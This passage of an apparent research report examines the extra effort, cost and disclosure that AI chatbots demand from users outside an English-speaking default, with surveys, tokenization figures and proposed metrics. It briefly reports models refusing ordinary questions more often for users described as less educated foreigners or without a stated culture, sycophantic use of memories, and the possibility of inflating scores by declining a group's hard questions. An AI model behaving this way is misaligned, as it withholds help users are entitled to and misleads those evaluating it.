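Adding context also means disclosing personal information. A Jain couple have to tell a company their religion to get a suitable menu, which the couple who wanted salmon and champagne don't have to do. Someone who asks for legal or medical advice may have to disclose their immigration status or an illness. The information can also make the model less helpful, as in the experiment where Claude refused far more questions when the prompt described the user as a less educated foreigner.

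Models add their own guesses to what users tell them. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave twelve models a few facts about each of 150 invented users and asked for personalised texts. Between 35% and 49% of the personal claims in those texts went beyond the facts provided, and some were stereotypes. If the system stores such a guess, it can influence later answers even though the user never said it.

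Finally, cultural context can affect answers to questions it has nothing to do with. In the experiment by Lee, Xu and colleagues, the instructions also affected sentences with no cultural cue, such as one about drinking something alone at home. With the short instruction, Llama's bias score for these sentences fell from 43.4 to 40.5, further from the balanced value of 50. A Korean user who mentions their background to get help with a family ceremony may not want it to influence the model's later drink suggestions.

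### Context from the system instead of the user

A chatbot could often get context about a user without making them explain it. Location data, for example, would provide the same information as the location line in *DiSCo*. But that line made models choose the local option only about half the time, and a location doesn't distinguish a Jain from a Catholic in Mumbai, or a resident from a tourist.

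*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested whether models use clues about a user's country from earlier messages. For example, a user might mention buying a thermometer from the French retailer Fnac. The model then had to read a value from a picture and give it in the right unit, such as Celsius for a French user and Fahrenheit for an American. The best model in each family could name the user's country about 80% of the time after one clue and almost always after two, but the models chose the right unit much less often.

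Stating the country outright narrowed this gap for all the models except Llama. Telling a model to work out the user's background before answering largely closed the gap in the stronger models, but smaller ones still lagged. The user doesn't have to write anything for this, but the extra reasoning costs money. On GPT-4o, an output token costs four times as much as an input token, so 50 tokens of reasoning would cost as much as 200 tokens of stated context.

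The choice of units also shows that the default user isn't always American. When prompts gave no clues about the user's country, models that guessed one most often guessed the United States, yet they mostly answered in metric units, so Americans have to ask again to get the units they use.

Memory stores facts from earlier conversations so that users don't have to repeat themselves, but assistants have difficulty using those facts only where they matter. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that assistants retrieved memories even when they were completely irrelevant, and that models gave them more weight than the user's question. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) cites work reporting that answers that use memories this way can seem distracting, sycophantic or intrusive.

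Handling memories better helps, but how much varies greatly. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, sorted stored facts by area of life instead of giving the model one long list. Their best format reduced leakage of facts into unrelated topics by an average of 8.8% across seven models. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, had the model reason about which memories the request called for, and this fixed 80% of the bad cases they had collected from a large commercial assistant. Because that figure covers only cases already known to be bad, it doesn't show how often the method would spoil a good answer. Memory also can't help in a first conversation, and it keeps sensitive facts that a user may have wanted to mention only once.

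A model can also ask the user for cultural context. There is little direct evidence on how well this works, but the cost is easy to estimate. At GPT-4o's prices, a 30-token question and a 10-token reply add about 0.07 cents to a simple exchange, compared with 0.55 cents for a second round after an unsuitable answer. If the question is the right one, asking saves money when more than about 12% of users would otherwise need that second round. A model should therefore ask when the user wants a wedding menu, but not when they want the boiling point of water. Refusing to guess is a cruder version of the same idea, because it leaves the user to work out what is missing. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of questions about cities and 32% of questions about names when the prompt didn't specify a culture.

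Developers who know their customers can put the context in the system prompt. A 39-token instruction would add about $10 a month to the $600 English bill of the support bot with 100,000 chats, and customers wouldn't have to write it themselves. The developer can also tune the wording and test it on the model in use, which is necessary because GPT-5 and DeepSeek responded so differently to the same countries. However, a mistake in the system prompt also reaches every customer. If the developer supplies an outdated guide to local customs, the results of Arif and colleagues suggest that models will follow it nearly every time.

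Arif and colleagues trained models to resist false statements about customs, using examples that contained them. After this training, 85% to 93% of answers stayed correct when the prompt contained a false statement. But the models also became 5 to 7 points less likely to follow a true one. The researchers warn that such a model could dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community. This risk is greatest for minorities within a country, because their customs are most likely to contradict what the model has learned about the country as a whole.

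## Surveys and interviews on the work users do

In experiments with cultural prompting, researchers write the extra context themselves. Other researchers have asked users how much of this work they do in everyday life. The answers are good evidence of what kinds of work users do, but much weaker evidence of how much more of it some groups do than others.

### Alignment debt in Kenya and Nigeria

In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) introduced that term for the burden on users when an AI system doesn't fit their language, culture or circumstances. The term covers far more than the effects of alignment training, including false answers and slow internet connections. They advertised a survey on social media and through university and professional networks in four African countries, and received 2,327 responses. After removing duplicate and suspicious responses and dropping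 Ghana and Senegal, where too few people had answered, they were left with 282 AI users in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria.

In one question, respondents ticked the "challenges and/or concerns" they had with AI tools, and they could choose several. Oyemike and colleagues sorted the options into four types of debt and counted a respondent as having a type if they ticked at least one of its options. They could classify 385 of the 411 respondents this way. The percentages in brackets in the table are shares of all 411.

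| Type of debt | Share of the 385 | Options that count towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | 51.9% | misunderstands my accent or language (29.0%), lacks cultural awareness (21.2%), is biased, judgemental or rude (8.5%) |
| Infrastructural | 43.1% | needs a stronger internet signal (29.2%), takes too long to load (16.3%) |
| Epistemic | 33.8% | doesn't show sources or reasoning (19.0%), gives wrong answers (9.2%), shares misinformation (8.8%) |
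| Interaction | 14.0% | I struggle with prompting or being understood (13.1%) |

The order of the four types depends partly on how many of the survey's options count towards each one. Interaction debt comes last because only one option counts towards it, yet more people ticked that option than complained of wrong answers. The percentages also don't measure how much work users do, since someone who worries that AI is biased but has never changed a prompt because of it counts the same as someone who rewrites every question.

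Everyone in the classified sample had at least one type of debt because Oyemike and colleagues left out six people who ticked only a privacy concern and 20 who only wrote in their own answer. If those 26 were included and had no debt, 93.7% would have at least one type. About two thirds of the classified respondents had exactly one type, 27% had two, and six people had all four.

Infrastructural debt was more common in Kenya than in Nigeria (47.0% against 33.9%), and so was interaction debt (17.4% against 6.1%). The other two types were about equally common in both countries. Oyemike and colleagues chose not to correct for making four comparisons. With a standard correction, only the difference in interaction debt remains statistically significant, and it is based on about 47 Kenyans and seven Nigerians with that type of debt. The Kenyan respondents were also younger and less likely to have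 a postgraduate degree, so age or education may explain the gap rather than country.

A more serious limitation is the lack of a comparison group of default users. People in London and Chicago also get wrong answers, wait for slow ones and struggle with prompts. Complaints about accent and culture are probably rarer there, but nobody can say how much rarer without using the same questionnaire in both places. The survey therefore shows that these problems are common among Kenyan and Nigerian users, but it doesn't show that they are more common there than elsewhere.

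The respondents were also unusually well placed to use AI. About 95% were under 35, 85% had higher education and 79% used AI every day. The questionnaire was in English and French, so it missed people who read only Swahili, Hausa or Yoruba. Oyemike and colleagues expect the burden to be greater in the wider population. That is likely for problems with language and internet access, although daily users also have more chances to run into problems.

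### Checking the answers

In the same survey, about 85% of respondents said they check what AI tells them, most often with Google. Among people with epistemic debt, 91.5% checked, compared with 80.8% of those without it. No other type of debt made a significant difference. People with infrastructural debt were slightly less likely to check than others (80.7% against 87.2%). That gap could be due to chance, but it would make sense, because checking requires the same internet connection that already gives them trouble.

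Oyemike and colleagues interpret the extra checking as work users must do because answers are unreliable. But checking could also lead to complaints, since people who check more answers will find more mistakes. Four out of five people without epistemic debt also checked answers, so most of the checking in this sample is an ordinary precaution.

People with more types of debt consulted more sources, on average 1.48 with one type, 1.64 with two, 1.95 with three and 3.50 with all four. The last figure comes from only six people. Across the whole sample the rank correlation was 0.147, so the number of debt types accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's ranking by number of sources. Even this weak link may exist only because some people tick more boxes than others, since both numbers are counts of ticked boxes.

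Checking an answer can take anything from a ten-second search to an afternoon in a library. The survey didn't record how long checking took or how much mobile data it used.

### Changing one's voice

Many AI systems that accept speech first turn it into text with a speech recognition program, and any mistake the program makes becomes part of the prompt. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, asked 215 Americans about voice technology such as Siri, Alexa, dictation and automated phone lines. Most were Black speakers in Atlanta, Black and French Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, Caribbean and Hispanic speakers in Miami Beach, or Native Americans in Tucson. The table shows the percentage who said they did each thing when a system failed to understand them. A dash means that the Atlanta version of the questionnaire didn't offer the option.

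| Response | Atlanta (86 people) | Gulf Coast (61) | Miami Beach (43) | Tucson (25) | All who had the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat what I said | 87.2 | 75.4 | 83.7 | 84.0 | 82.8 |
| Speak louder | – | 59.0 | 83.7 | 88.0 | 72.9 |
| Slow down | – | 68.9 | 72.1 | 76.0 | 71.3 |
| Do the task by hand | – | 59.0 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 69.0 |
| Enunciate more | – | 47.5 | 83.7 | 84.0 | 66.7 |
| Change the words | – | 54.1 | 60.5 | 72.0 | 59.7 |
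| "I just stop using it" | 47.7 | 36.1 | 55.8 | 80.0 | 49.8 |

In Atlanta, where the questionnaire had a single broader option, 58.1% said they changed the way they spoke. For some people this meant hiding their dialect. One person on the Gulf Coast described putting on a "white voice" for Siri when a request had to work straight away. Another spoke slowly and deliberately, as if to a foreigner, and found it awkward. A participant in Tucson thought about their speech much more than they did in daily life.

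Almost everyone has repeated a command to a phone, so the 82.8% is little evidence of a dialect effect unless the figure is lower for speakers of standard American English, and the study didn't survey any. Liang and Wassink do cite tests in which commercial systems made more errors with Black speakers than with white ones, so these participants probably repeat themselves more than most. But the questionnaire didn't ask how often they do it. If each attempt is independent, a person the system understands 95% of the time needs 1.05 attempts on average, and a person it understands 75% of the time needs 1.33. The second person repeats about six times as often, but both would give the same answer on the questionnaire. In practice, repeating the same words in the same accent may well fail again, which is a good reason to change one's voice instead.

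Some of the harm is emotional. Several participants blamed themselves even though they knew the system hadn't been built for people like them, and one in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Wenzel and Kaufman interviewed 16 multicultural users of voice assistants for *Designing for Harm Reduction* (2024) and suggested that an assistant should steer blame for a misunderstanding away from the user. They selected people whom voice assistants had misunderstood before, so the interviews help identify harms but can't show how common they are.

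Liang and Wassink also asked whether people would pay for a service that recognised diverse dialects better. About 63% said yes, including 37% who would pay every month. That suggests a solution is worth money to them, but the question was hypothetical. It also described the service as helping to undo bias, so some who said yes may have wanted to support that cause rather than to spare themselves inconvenience.

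### People who give up

Liang and Wassink recruited their 25 Tucson participants through a Yaqui cultural centre and a university office for Native American students. Of these, 20 said they stop using voice technology when it fails. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

Liang and Wassink count the answer "I just stop using it" as abandoning the technology altogether. But all their participants said they used voice technology regularly, so many probably meant that they give up on a particular request or device. Someone who types a message after two failed attempts at dictation could choose the same answer as someone who has thrown the speaker away.

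Both main studies recruited current users, so they mostly miss people who have given up. This can hide much of the burden. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot, 40 of them have serious trouble, and half of those 40 quit. In a survey of the 80 remaining users, 25% will report serious trouble instead of 40%. If the chatbot gets worse and all 40 quit, none of the remaining users will report serious trouble.

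Many people do seem to quit. Some of the Kenyan and Nigerian respondents said they gave up on AI when the mobile data cost more than the answer was worth. Liang and Wassink cite a study in which about 76% of people who found voice assistants too much work or worry would never go back to them. To count people who quit, researchers would have to survey the general population or follow new users from their first attempt.

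### Switching to English

Oyemike and colleagues cite earlier research in India in which people coped with AI systems by switching languages, simplifying their requests or giving up on features.

The clearest comparison comes from interviews with 42 students at leading universities in China, Japan and Mongolia (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *From Access to Realized Affordances*). The Japanese and Mongolian students mostly used the same kind of global products, such as ChatGPT. The Japanese students wrote mainly in Japanese, but several Mongolians had moved to English or Korean because the answers in Mongolian were worse. One Mongolian student translated text into English first and then asked ChatGPT whether native speakers would understand it. The comparison with the Japanese students, which the larger surveys lack, makes it more likely that the quality of the answers caused the switch. With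 13 students in Japan and 14 in Mongolia, the interviews can't show how common switching languages is, and they took place in 2024 and early 2025, before models improved in many smaller languages.

In Curaçao and Aruba, most people speak Papiamentu (spelled Papiamento in Aruba), Dutch, English and Spanish. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) asked 42 students there which language they used most in different settings. About 83% named Papiamentu for friends and 60% named Dutch for university, but 67% named English for AI. English didn't come first in any other setting, so habit alone is unlikely to explain the choice. The students didn't report feeling less comfortable switching languages with a chatbot than with a person, but this measure is weak because their answers to two opposite versions of the question were essentially unrelated.

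Usage data show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was generally higher than the estimated share of the population who know English, while in Europe and the Americas it was generally lower. Languages in which models scored badly on a standard exam hardly appeared, and African languages were almost absent.

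People may have switched to English because the chatbot was bad at their own language, or English speakers may have been the first to try it. Both explanations fit the data, and Daepp and Slaughter don't claim to know the cause. In either case, anyone who couldn't write English and found the chatbot useless in their own language would be missing from the data, especially since the study left out people with fewer than five conversations.

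Programmers who think about code in English lose little by using it with a language model. In *Explain in Plain Language Questions with Indic Languages* (2024), most of the Indian programming students preferred to describe code in English, often because they had learned the subject in it. But one student whose requests worked well in English struggled to get answers in plain Hindi. *Breaking the Programming Language Barrier* (2024) describes a trade-off for some students between expressing themselves more easily in their own language and getting better results in English. People asking about a family quarrel or chest pain may lose a lot by switching to English.

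### Longer prompts and weaker first answers

People who write in English may still have to explain where they live. In *Behind India's ChatGPT Conversations*, Khona (2025) asked urban professionals in India to paste their latest prompts exactly as typed. The 238 prompts, from 40 people, were all in English or Hinglish. Some contained phrases such as "in Mumbai" or "for Indian men", and others gave sums in lakhs and crores, the Indian units for a hundred thousand and ten million.

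The prompts averaged about 1,080 characters, compared with 296 in the WildChat collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Khona takes this as a sign that users were supplying detailed context. But length is a weak measure of context, since a phrase like "for Indian men" has only 14 characters and a pasted email can have a thousand. Professionals who use ChatGPT for work every day may also write long prompts in any country, so a fair comparison would need similar professionals elsewhere with similar tasks.

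Naming the place may not be enough if the user's English is weak. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese prompts for writing tasks into English of varying quality. They rated the English from 1 to 4 on aspects such as vocabulary, organisation and grammar, gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open models, and had another model score the answers from 1 to 5. For the aspects they kept in the analysis, each extra point in the prompt's rating raised the answer's score by 0.04 to 0.14 points. The models copied weak vocabulary and poor organisation into their answers, but not spelling mistakes. Someone who asks for help with an email because their English is limited may therefore get a weaker email.

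Zhou and colleagues argue that such users start at a disadvantage and must spend extra turns, time and effort to catch up. They measured only the first answer, so the number of extra turns people need is unknown. Each aspect alone also has a small effect, at most about 0.4 points between the worst and best prompts, which many users might not notice.

A specialised assistant could spare users some of the explaining. In *Exploring Culturally Informed AI Assistants*, Egede, Al Haque and colleagues (2025) put the same 271 questions about Black culture and the African diaspora to ChatGPT and to ChatBlackGPT, which Black developers built for Black users. The two gave much of the same advice in a similar tone, but ChatBlackGPT added more history, such as why historically Black colleges matter to Black communities. Its answers were also harder to read, mostly at college level, while ChatGPT's were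 mostly at high school level. No users took part, so Egede and colleagues can't say whether the added context saved anyone a follow-up question or just gave them more to read.

### What chat logs could add

Chat logs record what people typed, so they avoid the problems of memory and tick-boxes. They could show whether someone who writes in Hindi has to rephrase a request more often than someone who writes in English. Comparisons of this kind are hard to find, although researchers have studied the logs for many other purposes:

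- *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) used WildChat conversations in eight languages to measure how far users and models adopt each other's style.
- *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) looked for conversations that had gone wrong, but only among the English ones, which make up less than half of WildChat.
- *ShareChat* (2025) describes a newer collection of 142,808 conversations with an average of 4.62 turns. About 62% are in English and 18% in Japanese, and no other language reaches 3%.

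The experiment in Curaçao and Aruba also produced logs. In one clear example of extra work, a student wrote in Papiamentu, the chatbot replied in Spanish, and the student had to tell it to speak Papiamentu. But Bush and colleagues limited each conversation to five minutes and told the chatbot to keep asking questions, so the number of turns is a poor measure of how much effort the students needed.

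A comparison by language seems feasible with existing data. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), WildChat includes each user's approximate location and a scrambled version of their internet address, which would help researchers follow one person across several conversations. They would have to compare similar requests, because people may use English for code and Hindi for family matters. WildChat ends in May 2024, so it can't show how much work people do with current models.

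Counting turns alone could be misleading. Suppose 100 people ask a question in English, and 80 are satisfied after one turn and 20 after three. The average is 1.4 turns. If 100 people ask in another language, and 50 are satisfied after one turn and 50 give up after one, the average is 1.0. The group that was served worse would appear to have done less work, so researchers who study logs also have to establish whether each person got a usable answer.

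## A combined measure of the burden

A fair comparison between two users has to include both what they spend and whether they end up with a usable answer. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine the two by dividing the average cost of one attempt, C, by the chance that it succeeds, R:

cost-of-pass = C ÷ R

If every attempt has the same chance of success, R, regardless of earlier attempts, a user needs 1 ÷ R attempts on average. If a model never solves the problem, the cost-of-pass is infinite. Ren, Shen and colleagues used the same calculation for bug fixes in English and Chinese.

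To estimate R, Erol and colleagues recommend running the same prompt several times on each problem. For C, they multiply the average number of tokens by current prices and add any other charges, such as fees for outside tools. They found that getting a correct answer can cost more with a cheap model than with an expensive one. Llama 3.1 8B cost about 0.005 cents per problem on two-digit additions, compared with 1.9 cents for OpenAI's o1. But on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, Llama cost $15.33 per problem and o1 cost $2.85. These amounts assume that the user hires a human expert whenever that is cheaper, which keeps the cost finite even for problems a model never solves.

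### Cost per acceptable answer

Erol and colleagues compare models. To compare groups of users, C has to be what a member of the group spends on an attempt, and R the chance that the answer meets a fixed standard. The result is the cost per acceptable answer. Its ratio between a group and English-speaking default users is

premium × (1 + extra context) × (R for default users ÷ R for the group)

In the following example, only the premium is a measured value. It is the one for Marathi on GPT-4o's tokenizer.

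| | English user | Marathi user | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the exchange in English tokens | 500 | 500 | assumed |
| Extra context | none | 12% | assumed |
| Tokenization premium | 1 | 1.82 | measured |
| Chance of an acceptable answer | 0.9 | 0.7 | assumed |
| Tokens per attempt | 500 | 1,019 | calculated |
| Tokens per acceptable answer | 556 | 1,456 | calculated |

The ratio is 1.82 × 1.12 × (0.9 ÷ 0.7), or about 2.6. It would be 1.44 with a perfectly fair tokenizer, and 2.04 with equally good answers. If only 50% of the Marathi answers were acceptable, instead of the assumed 70%, the ratio would be 3.7.

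The ratio is a little lower in money. Suppose the 500 tokens are a 100-token question and a 400-token answer. The extra context goes into the question, and GPT-4o's input tokens cost a quarter as much as its output tokens, so 12% more tokens add only 3.5% to the bill. An acceptable answer then costs 0.47 cents in English and 1.14 cents in Marathi, a ratio of 2.4.

### Repeated failures and people who give up

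The calculation assumes that each attempt starts a new conversation. In a real conversation, the second attempt also resends the first question and answer as input. If every correction is as long as the original question, this raises the cost to 0.49 cents in English and 1.30 cents in Marathi. The ratio rises to 2.7 because the Marathi user needs corrections more often.

Failures also tend to repeat. A success rate of 0.7 could mean that every Marathi question succeeds on 70% of attempts, or that 70% of the questions always succeed and the rest always fail. The formula gives 1.43 attempts in both cases if researchers use the overall average, but in the second case three users in ten would never succeed, however often they tried. This is a good reason to estimate the success rate separately for each question. Repeating an identical prompt isn't quite enough, because real users rephrase a question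 that has failed.

The number of tokens used per acceptable answer can be the same whether people give up or keep trying. Suppose every Marathi user stops after one attempt. Out of 100 people, 70 get an acceptable answer, and all 100 together use 101,920 tokens. That is 1,456 tokens per acceptable answer, the same as if everyone had kept trying until they succeeded. This measure should therefore be reported with the share of people who got an acceptable answer.

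The measure can also include what people pay for help after they give up, as Erol and colleagues do with their human expert. If both users try once and pay someone $1 for the answer when the model fails, the average cost is 10.4 cents for the English user and 30.8 cents for the Marathi user. The ratio is now about 3, because help costs far more than tokens and the Marathi user needs it three times as often. When failure is expensive, the gap in failure rates can matter much more than the premium.

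A refusal should also count as a failure, because otherwise a model could improve its score for a group by declining that group's difficult questions. Câmara argues for measures that a model can't inflate by abstaining, and proposes accuracy per joule of energy as a design goal. If accuracy is the share of attempts that succeed, this is the inverse of cost-of-pass, with energy in place of money.

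### Putting a price on time

The price of tokens is usually a small part of the user's burden in getting an answer. Assume that the English user earns $10 an hour and spends one minute on each attempt, and that the Marathi user earns $2 an hour and spends two minutes. The table shows two ways to combine the token price and the user's time into one unit.

| Per acceptable answer | English user | Marathi user | Ratio |
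|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for tokens | 0.47 cents | 1.14 cents | 2.4 |
| Time spent | 1.1 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 2.6 |
| Total in cents, with time valued at the user's wage | 19.0 | 10.7 | 0.6 |
| Total in minutes, with the charge as working time | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The Marathi user pays more and waits longer, yet seems to have the lighter burden when time is valued at each person's wage. Economists often value time this way, but here it makes a poor person's minute count for a fifth of a rich person's. Converting the charge into working time avoids this. It also shows that the charge for tokens adds little to the burden in this example, since the Marathi user would have to work about 20 seconds to pay it. Where one group is worse off on every measure, researchers don't need a common unit to compare the groups' burdens.

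The formula has no term for the user's knowledge either. Someone who doesn't know the local customs may accept bad advice on the first attempt, and if the user is the only judge, that counts as a success that took little effort.

### Effort that tokens and minutes miss

Some costs are hard to express in minutes, such as embarrassment or the loss of privacy. Suh, Shahriaree and colleagues (2016), in *User Burden Scale*, developed a questionnaire of 20 items for computing systems in general. It has six parts:

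- difficulty of use
- physical burden
- time and social burden
- mental and emotional burden
- privacy
- financial burden

Suh and colleagues checked that the items gave consistent results and agreed with similar scales. They also compared systems people had abandoned with systems still in use. That comparison is useful here because surveys of current AI users mostly miss people who have quit.

Oyemike and colleagues object that the User Burden Scale was made for ordinary software and tested on online survey samples. They think it misses burdens specific to AI, such as poor cultural fit, the effort of checking answers and the difficulty of writing prompts. Their own count of debt types covers the right subjects, but two mild problems score higher than one that makes the system useless. A better instrument would probably combine the scale's graded answers with new items on context, checking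 and rephrasing. Researchers would then have to test whether people in different countries use the answer options in the same way, because a group that is more reluctant to complain could have a heavier burden than another group with the same score.

### A protocol for comparing languages

The parts of the burden that don't depend on a human user are easier to measure. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* presents an October 2026 protocol for a planned test of three open-weight models on the same 240 puzzles in English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Swahili and Thai. The puzzles include arithmetic, scheduling and logical deduction, and a program can check every answer.

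Each puzzle begins as an abstract description. Templates in each language turn it into text, so the other versions are not translated from English. Two qualified readers of the language review each template independently, and a third settles any disagreement.

The protocol separates the language of the question from the language of the model's visible reasoning. For Hindi, it has four conditions:

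| Question | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| Hindi | Hindi |
| Hindi | English |
| English | Hindi |
| English | English |

Each of the seven other languages has three conditions of its own and shares the English-only condition, so there are 7 × 3 + 1 = 22 conditions. With 240 puzzles, three models and three limits on the length of the reasoning, there would be 47,520 runs. Comparing the top two rows would show how much reasoning in Hindi adds to the burden when the question stays the same. A separate experiment would isolate the burden of the answer by copying a model's exact internal state at the end of its reasoning and having the model write the answer from that state in each of the eight languages.

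Runs that time out, run out of memory or produce no valid answer stay in the results, along with the tokens and time they used. The main way of combining quality and cost is a curve showing the share of all runs that are correct and cost no more than c:

G(c) = Pr(correct and cost ≤ c)

This measure differs from accuracy among the runs that stay within the budget. If 40 of 100 runs stay within the budget and 36 of those are correct, accuracy among them is 90%, but only 36% of all runs gave a correct answer within the budget. A model that gives up early on hard questions could score very well on the first of these figures.

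The same idea can be applied to users who retry until their budget runs out. With the numbers from the Marathi example, and ignoring resent text, the share who get an acceptable answer is:

| Budget in tokens | English users | Marathi users |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 90% | 0% |
| 1,100 | 99% | 70% |
| 2,100 | 99.99% | 91% |

On a small budget, the Marathi user can't finish one exchange, while on a large one most people in both groups succeed. A single ratio of 2.6 doesn't show this difference, so the curve is more useful for people on limited plans. The curve also stays meaningful when some questions never get a successful answer.

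The protocol measures only part of the burden. Its puzzles have the same answer everywhere, so they can't test whether a model's answer suits the user's circumstances. The protocol also involves no users and doesn't compare models before and after alignment training.

### Testing whether alignment shifts the burden

Earlier comparisons of base and aligned models measured the models' answers rather than users' effort. To test how preference training affects effort, researchers could make three copies of a chat model that has had supervised tuning. They would leave the first unchanged, train the second on preferences pooled from the usual raters, and train the third on the same number of preferences from raters balanced across groups. Comparing the first two copies would show how preference training changed the effort required of each group. Comparing the second and third would show how much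 that change depended on the choice of raters. All three copies would use the same tokenizer, so the tokenization premium couldn't explain any difference between them.

The participants should include default users, which the surveys in Kenya and Nigeria lacked. A pilot could identify them as the people who most often get an acceptable first answer without adding context. The study could randomly assign Marathi speakers fluent in English to use one language or the other, to separate the effect of language from that of circumstances.

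Everyone would get the same tasks, such as planning a menu for a family wedding or replying to a landlord, where the acceptable answer differs from person to person. A few questions with the same answer for everyone would serve as a control. If a group's burden rose on the menu task but not on the control questions, poor fit would be a more likely cause than a general loss of ability.

Several members of each group would judge that group's answers by criteria fixed in advance, without knowing which copy wrote each answer. One group's judges may be stricter than another's, so it is safer to compare two copies within a group, where the same judges rate both, than to compare groups directly. Participants would also say whether the answers satisfied them. An answer that satisfies the participant but fails the judges' criteria contains a mistake the participant didn't notice.

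The experiment needs a stopping rule, for example five turns or ten minutes. Participants could quit earlier, but their time and tokens would still count in the totals. Afterwards they would fill in a questionnaire based on the User Burden Scale. If each person did one task, the experiment would need about 350 people per group for each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of acceptable answers from 70% to 60%.

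The results should be read as changes within each group, because a ratio between groups can mislead. Suppose training cuts the time per acceptable answer from 10 minutes to 2 for default users and from 12 minutes to 4 for another group. The ratio rises from 1.2 to 2, although both groups save 8 minutes. The results are evidence of burden shifting only if the training makes the model easier for some people and harder for others, as when default users save 8 minutes but the other group's time rises from 12 minutes to 15.

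### What should be equal?

Even with perfect measurements, people could disagree about what counts as fair. Providers charge everyone the same price per token, and Petrov and colleagues object that users of some languages therefore pay at least 2.5 times as much as English users for the same task. Charging the same price for the same content would mean pricing a Marathi token at 55% of an English token.

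Equal cost per acceptable answer is a more demanding standard. It comes closest to addressing who bears the burden of making a system usable, the question Oyemike and colleagues want to put at the centre of fairness. To meet it, a provider would have to price Marathi tokens at 38% of the English price. But a discount wouldn't give users back their time or correct wrong answers. A provider could instead refund failed attempts, which would give it a reason to improve the answers. Refunds would lower the ratio in tokens paid for only from 2.6 to 2.04, since the premium and the extra context would remain, and there would be disputes about which answers had failed.

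A different standard is that no group should end up worse off than before. This is a natural test of whether alignment has shifted a burden, but a poor test of whether burdens are shared fairly. A change that saves default users 8 minutes and everyone else nothing would pass, while a fairer tokenizer that saves Khmer speakers 79 tokens but adds 14 for English speakers would fail. Someone who cares mainly about reducing the largest burdens would accept the new tokenizer, and that seems the better judgement when the losses are small and fall on the people with the smallest burdens.

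The main argument for equal prices per token is that prices should follow the cost of computing. If Marathi speakers don't pay for the extra computing their longer texts require, other customers or the provider must.

Critics reply that this cost depends on how tokenizers are designed. Arnett et al. reduced the differences between languages by changing how they built the tokenizers, and *The Hidden Cost of Tokenization* (2026) calls tokenization "an active design decision". On this view, a provider that built its tokenizer around English can't justify charging more for other languages on the grounds that they use more tokens. Ahia et al. had already asked providers for fairer pricing in 2023.

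The tokenizer experiments make this reply more convincing for scripts such as Khmer than for languages in Latin letters, and for a provider's next model than for its current one. But the argument from computing cost doesn't fully support today's prices either. Energy use doesn't closely follow the token count, so a price based on computing cost might not rise in exact proportion to the number of tokens.

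Falling prices may make the dispute less urgent. According to IT之家, Reddy, who heads the Indian company Maya Research, expects the direct effect of the cost gap to shrink as tokens get cheaper, though he still wants tokenizers redesigned. If prices fell by 90%, the gap in the worked example would shrink from 0.67 cents to 0.07 cents per acceptable answer. But the ratio would stay at 2.4, and the Marathi user would still spend almost three minutes on each answer.

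### Publishing costs and results by language

People on different sides of this dispute could agree that providers should publish more. IT之家 reports that Choudhury, a co-founder of the Indian investment fund Activate AI, wants all the major AI laboratories to report results for each language and the cost of equally difficult tasks in it. He thinks that complete equality may be unrealistic, but that large and lasting gaps need an explanation and a plan. He also wants the laboratories to commit to measurable progress in the languages they support worst.

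Roy and colleagues ask for token statistics by language in model cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and limits. They also propose dividing the advertised context window by the premium. By their figures, GPT-4o's window of 128,000 tokens holds as much Bengali text as would take about 82,000 tokens in English, and as much Yoruba as would take about 54,000. They want separate figures for fields such as law and health, because specialist vocabulary changes the token count. They note that none of these figures measures the quality of the answers.

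A combined measure needs costs and results from the same test runs. A provider that already publishes accuracy by language, as Anthropic does, could publish the tokens billed in those runs, including those for reasoning and failed attempts. Anyone could then calculate the cost per correct answer. Customers can also run their own tests. Câmara has designed an audit of eight tests that a buyer can run without access to a model's parameters, and a company choosing a model for Marathi speakers could run its own requests in both languages.

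Cost per correct answer would be a poor target by itself, because a provider could lower it by shortening Marathi answers, and a multiple-choice test wouldn't measure the loss of explanation. The published figures would also need to include Marathi speakers' ratings of full answers to ordinary requests and the number of turns needed to get those answers.
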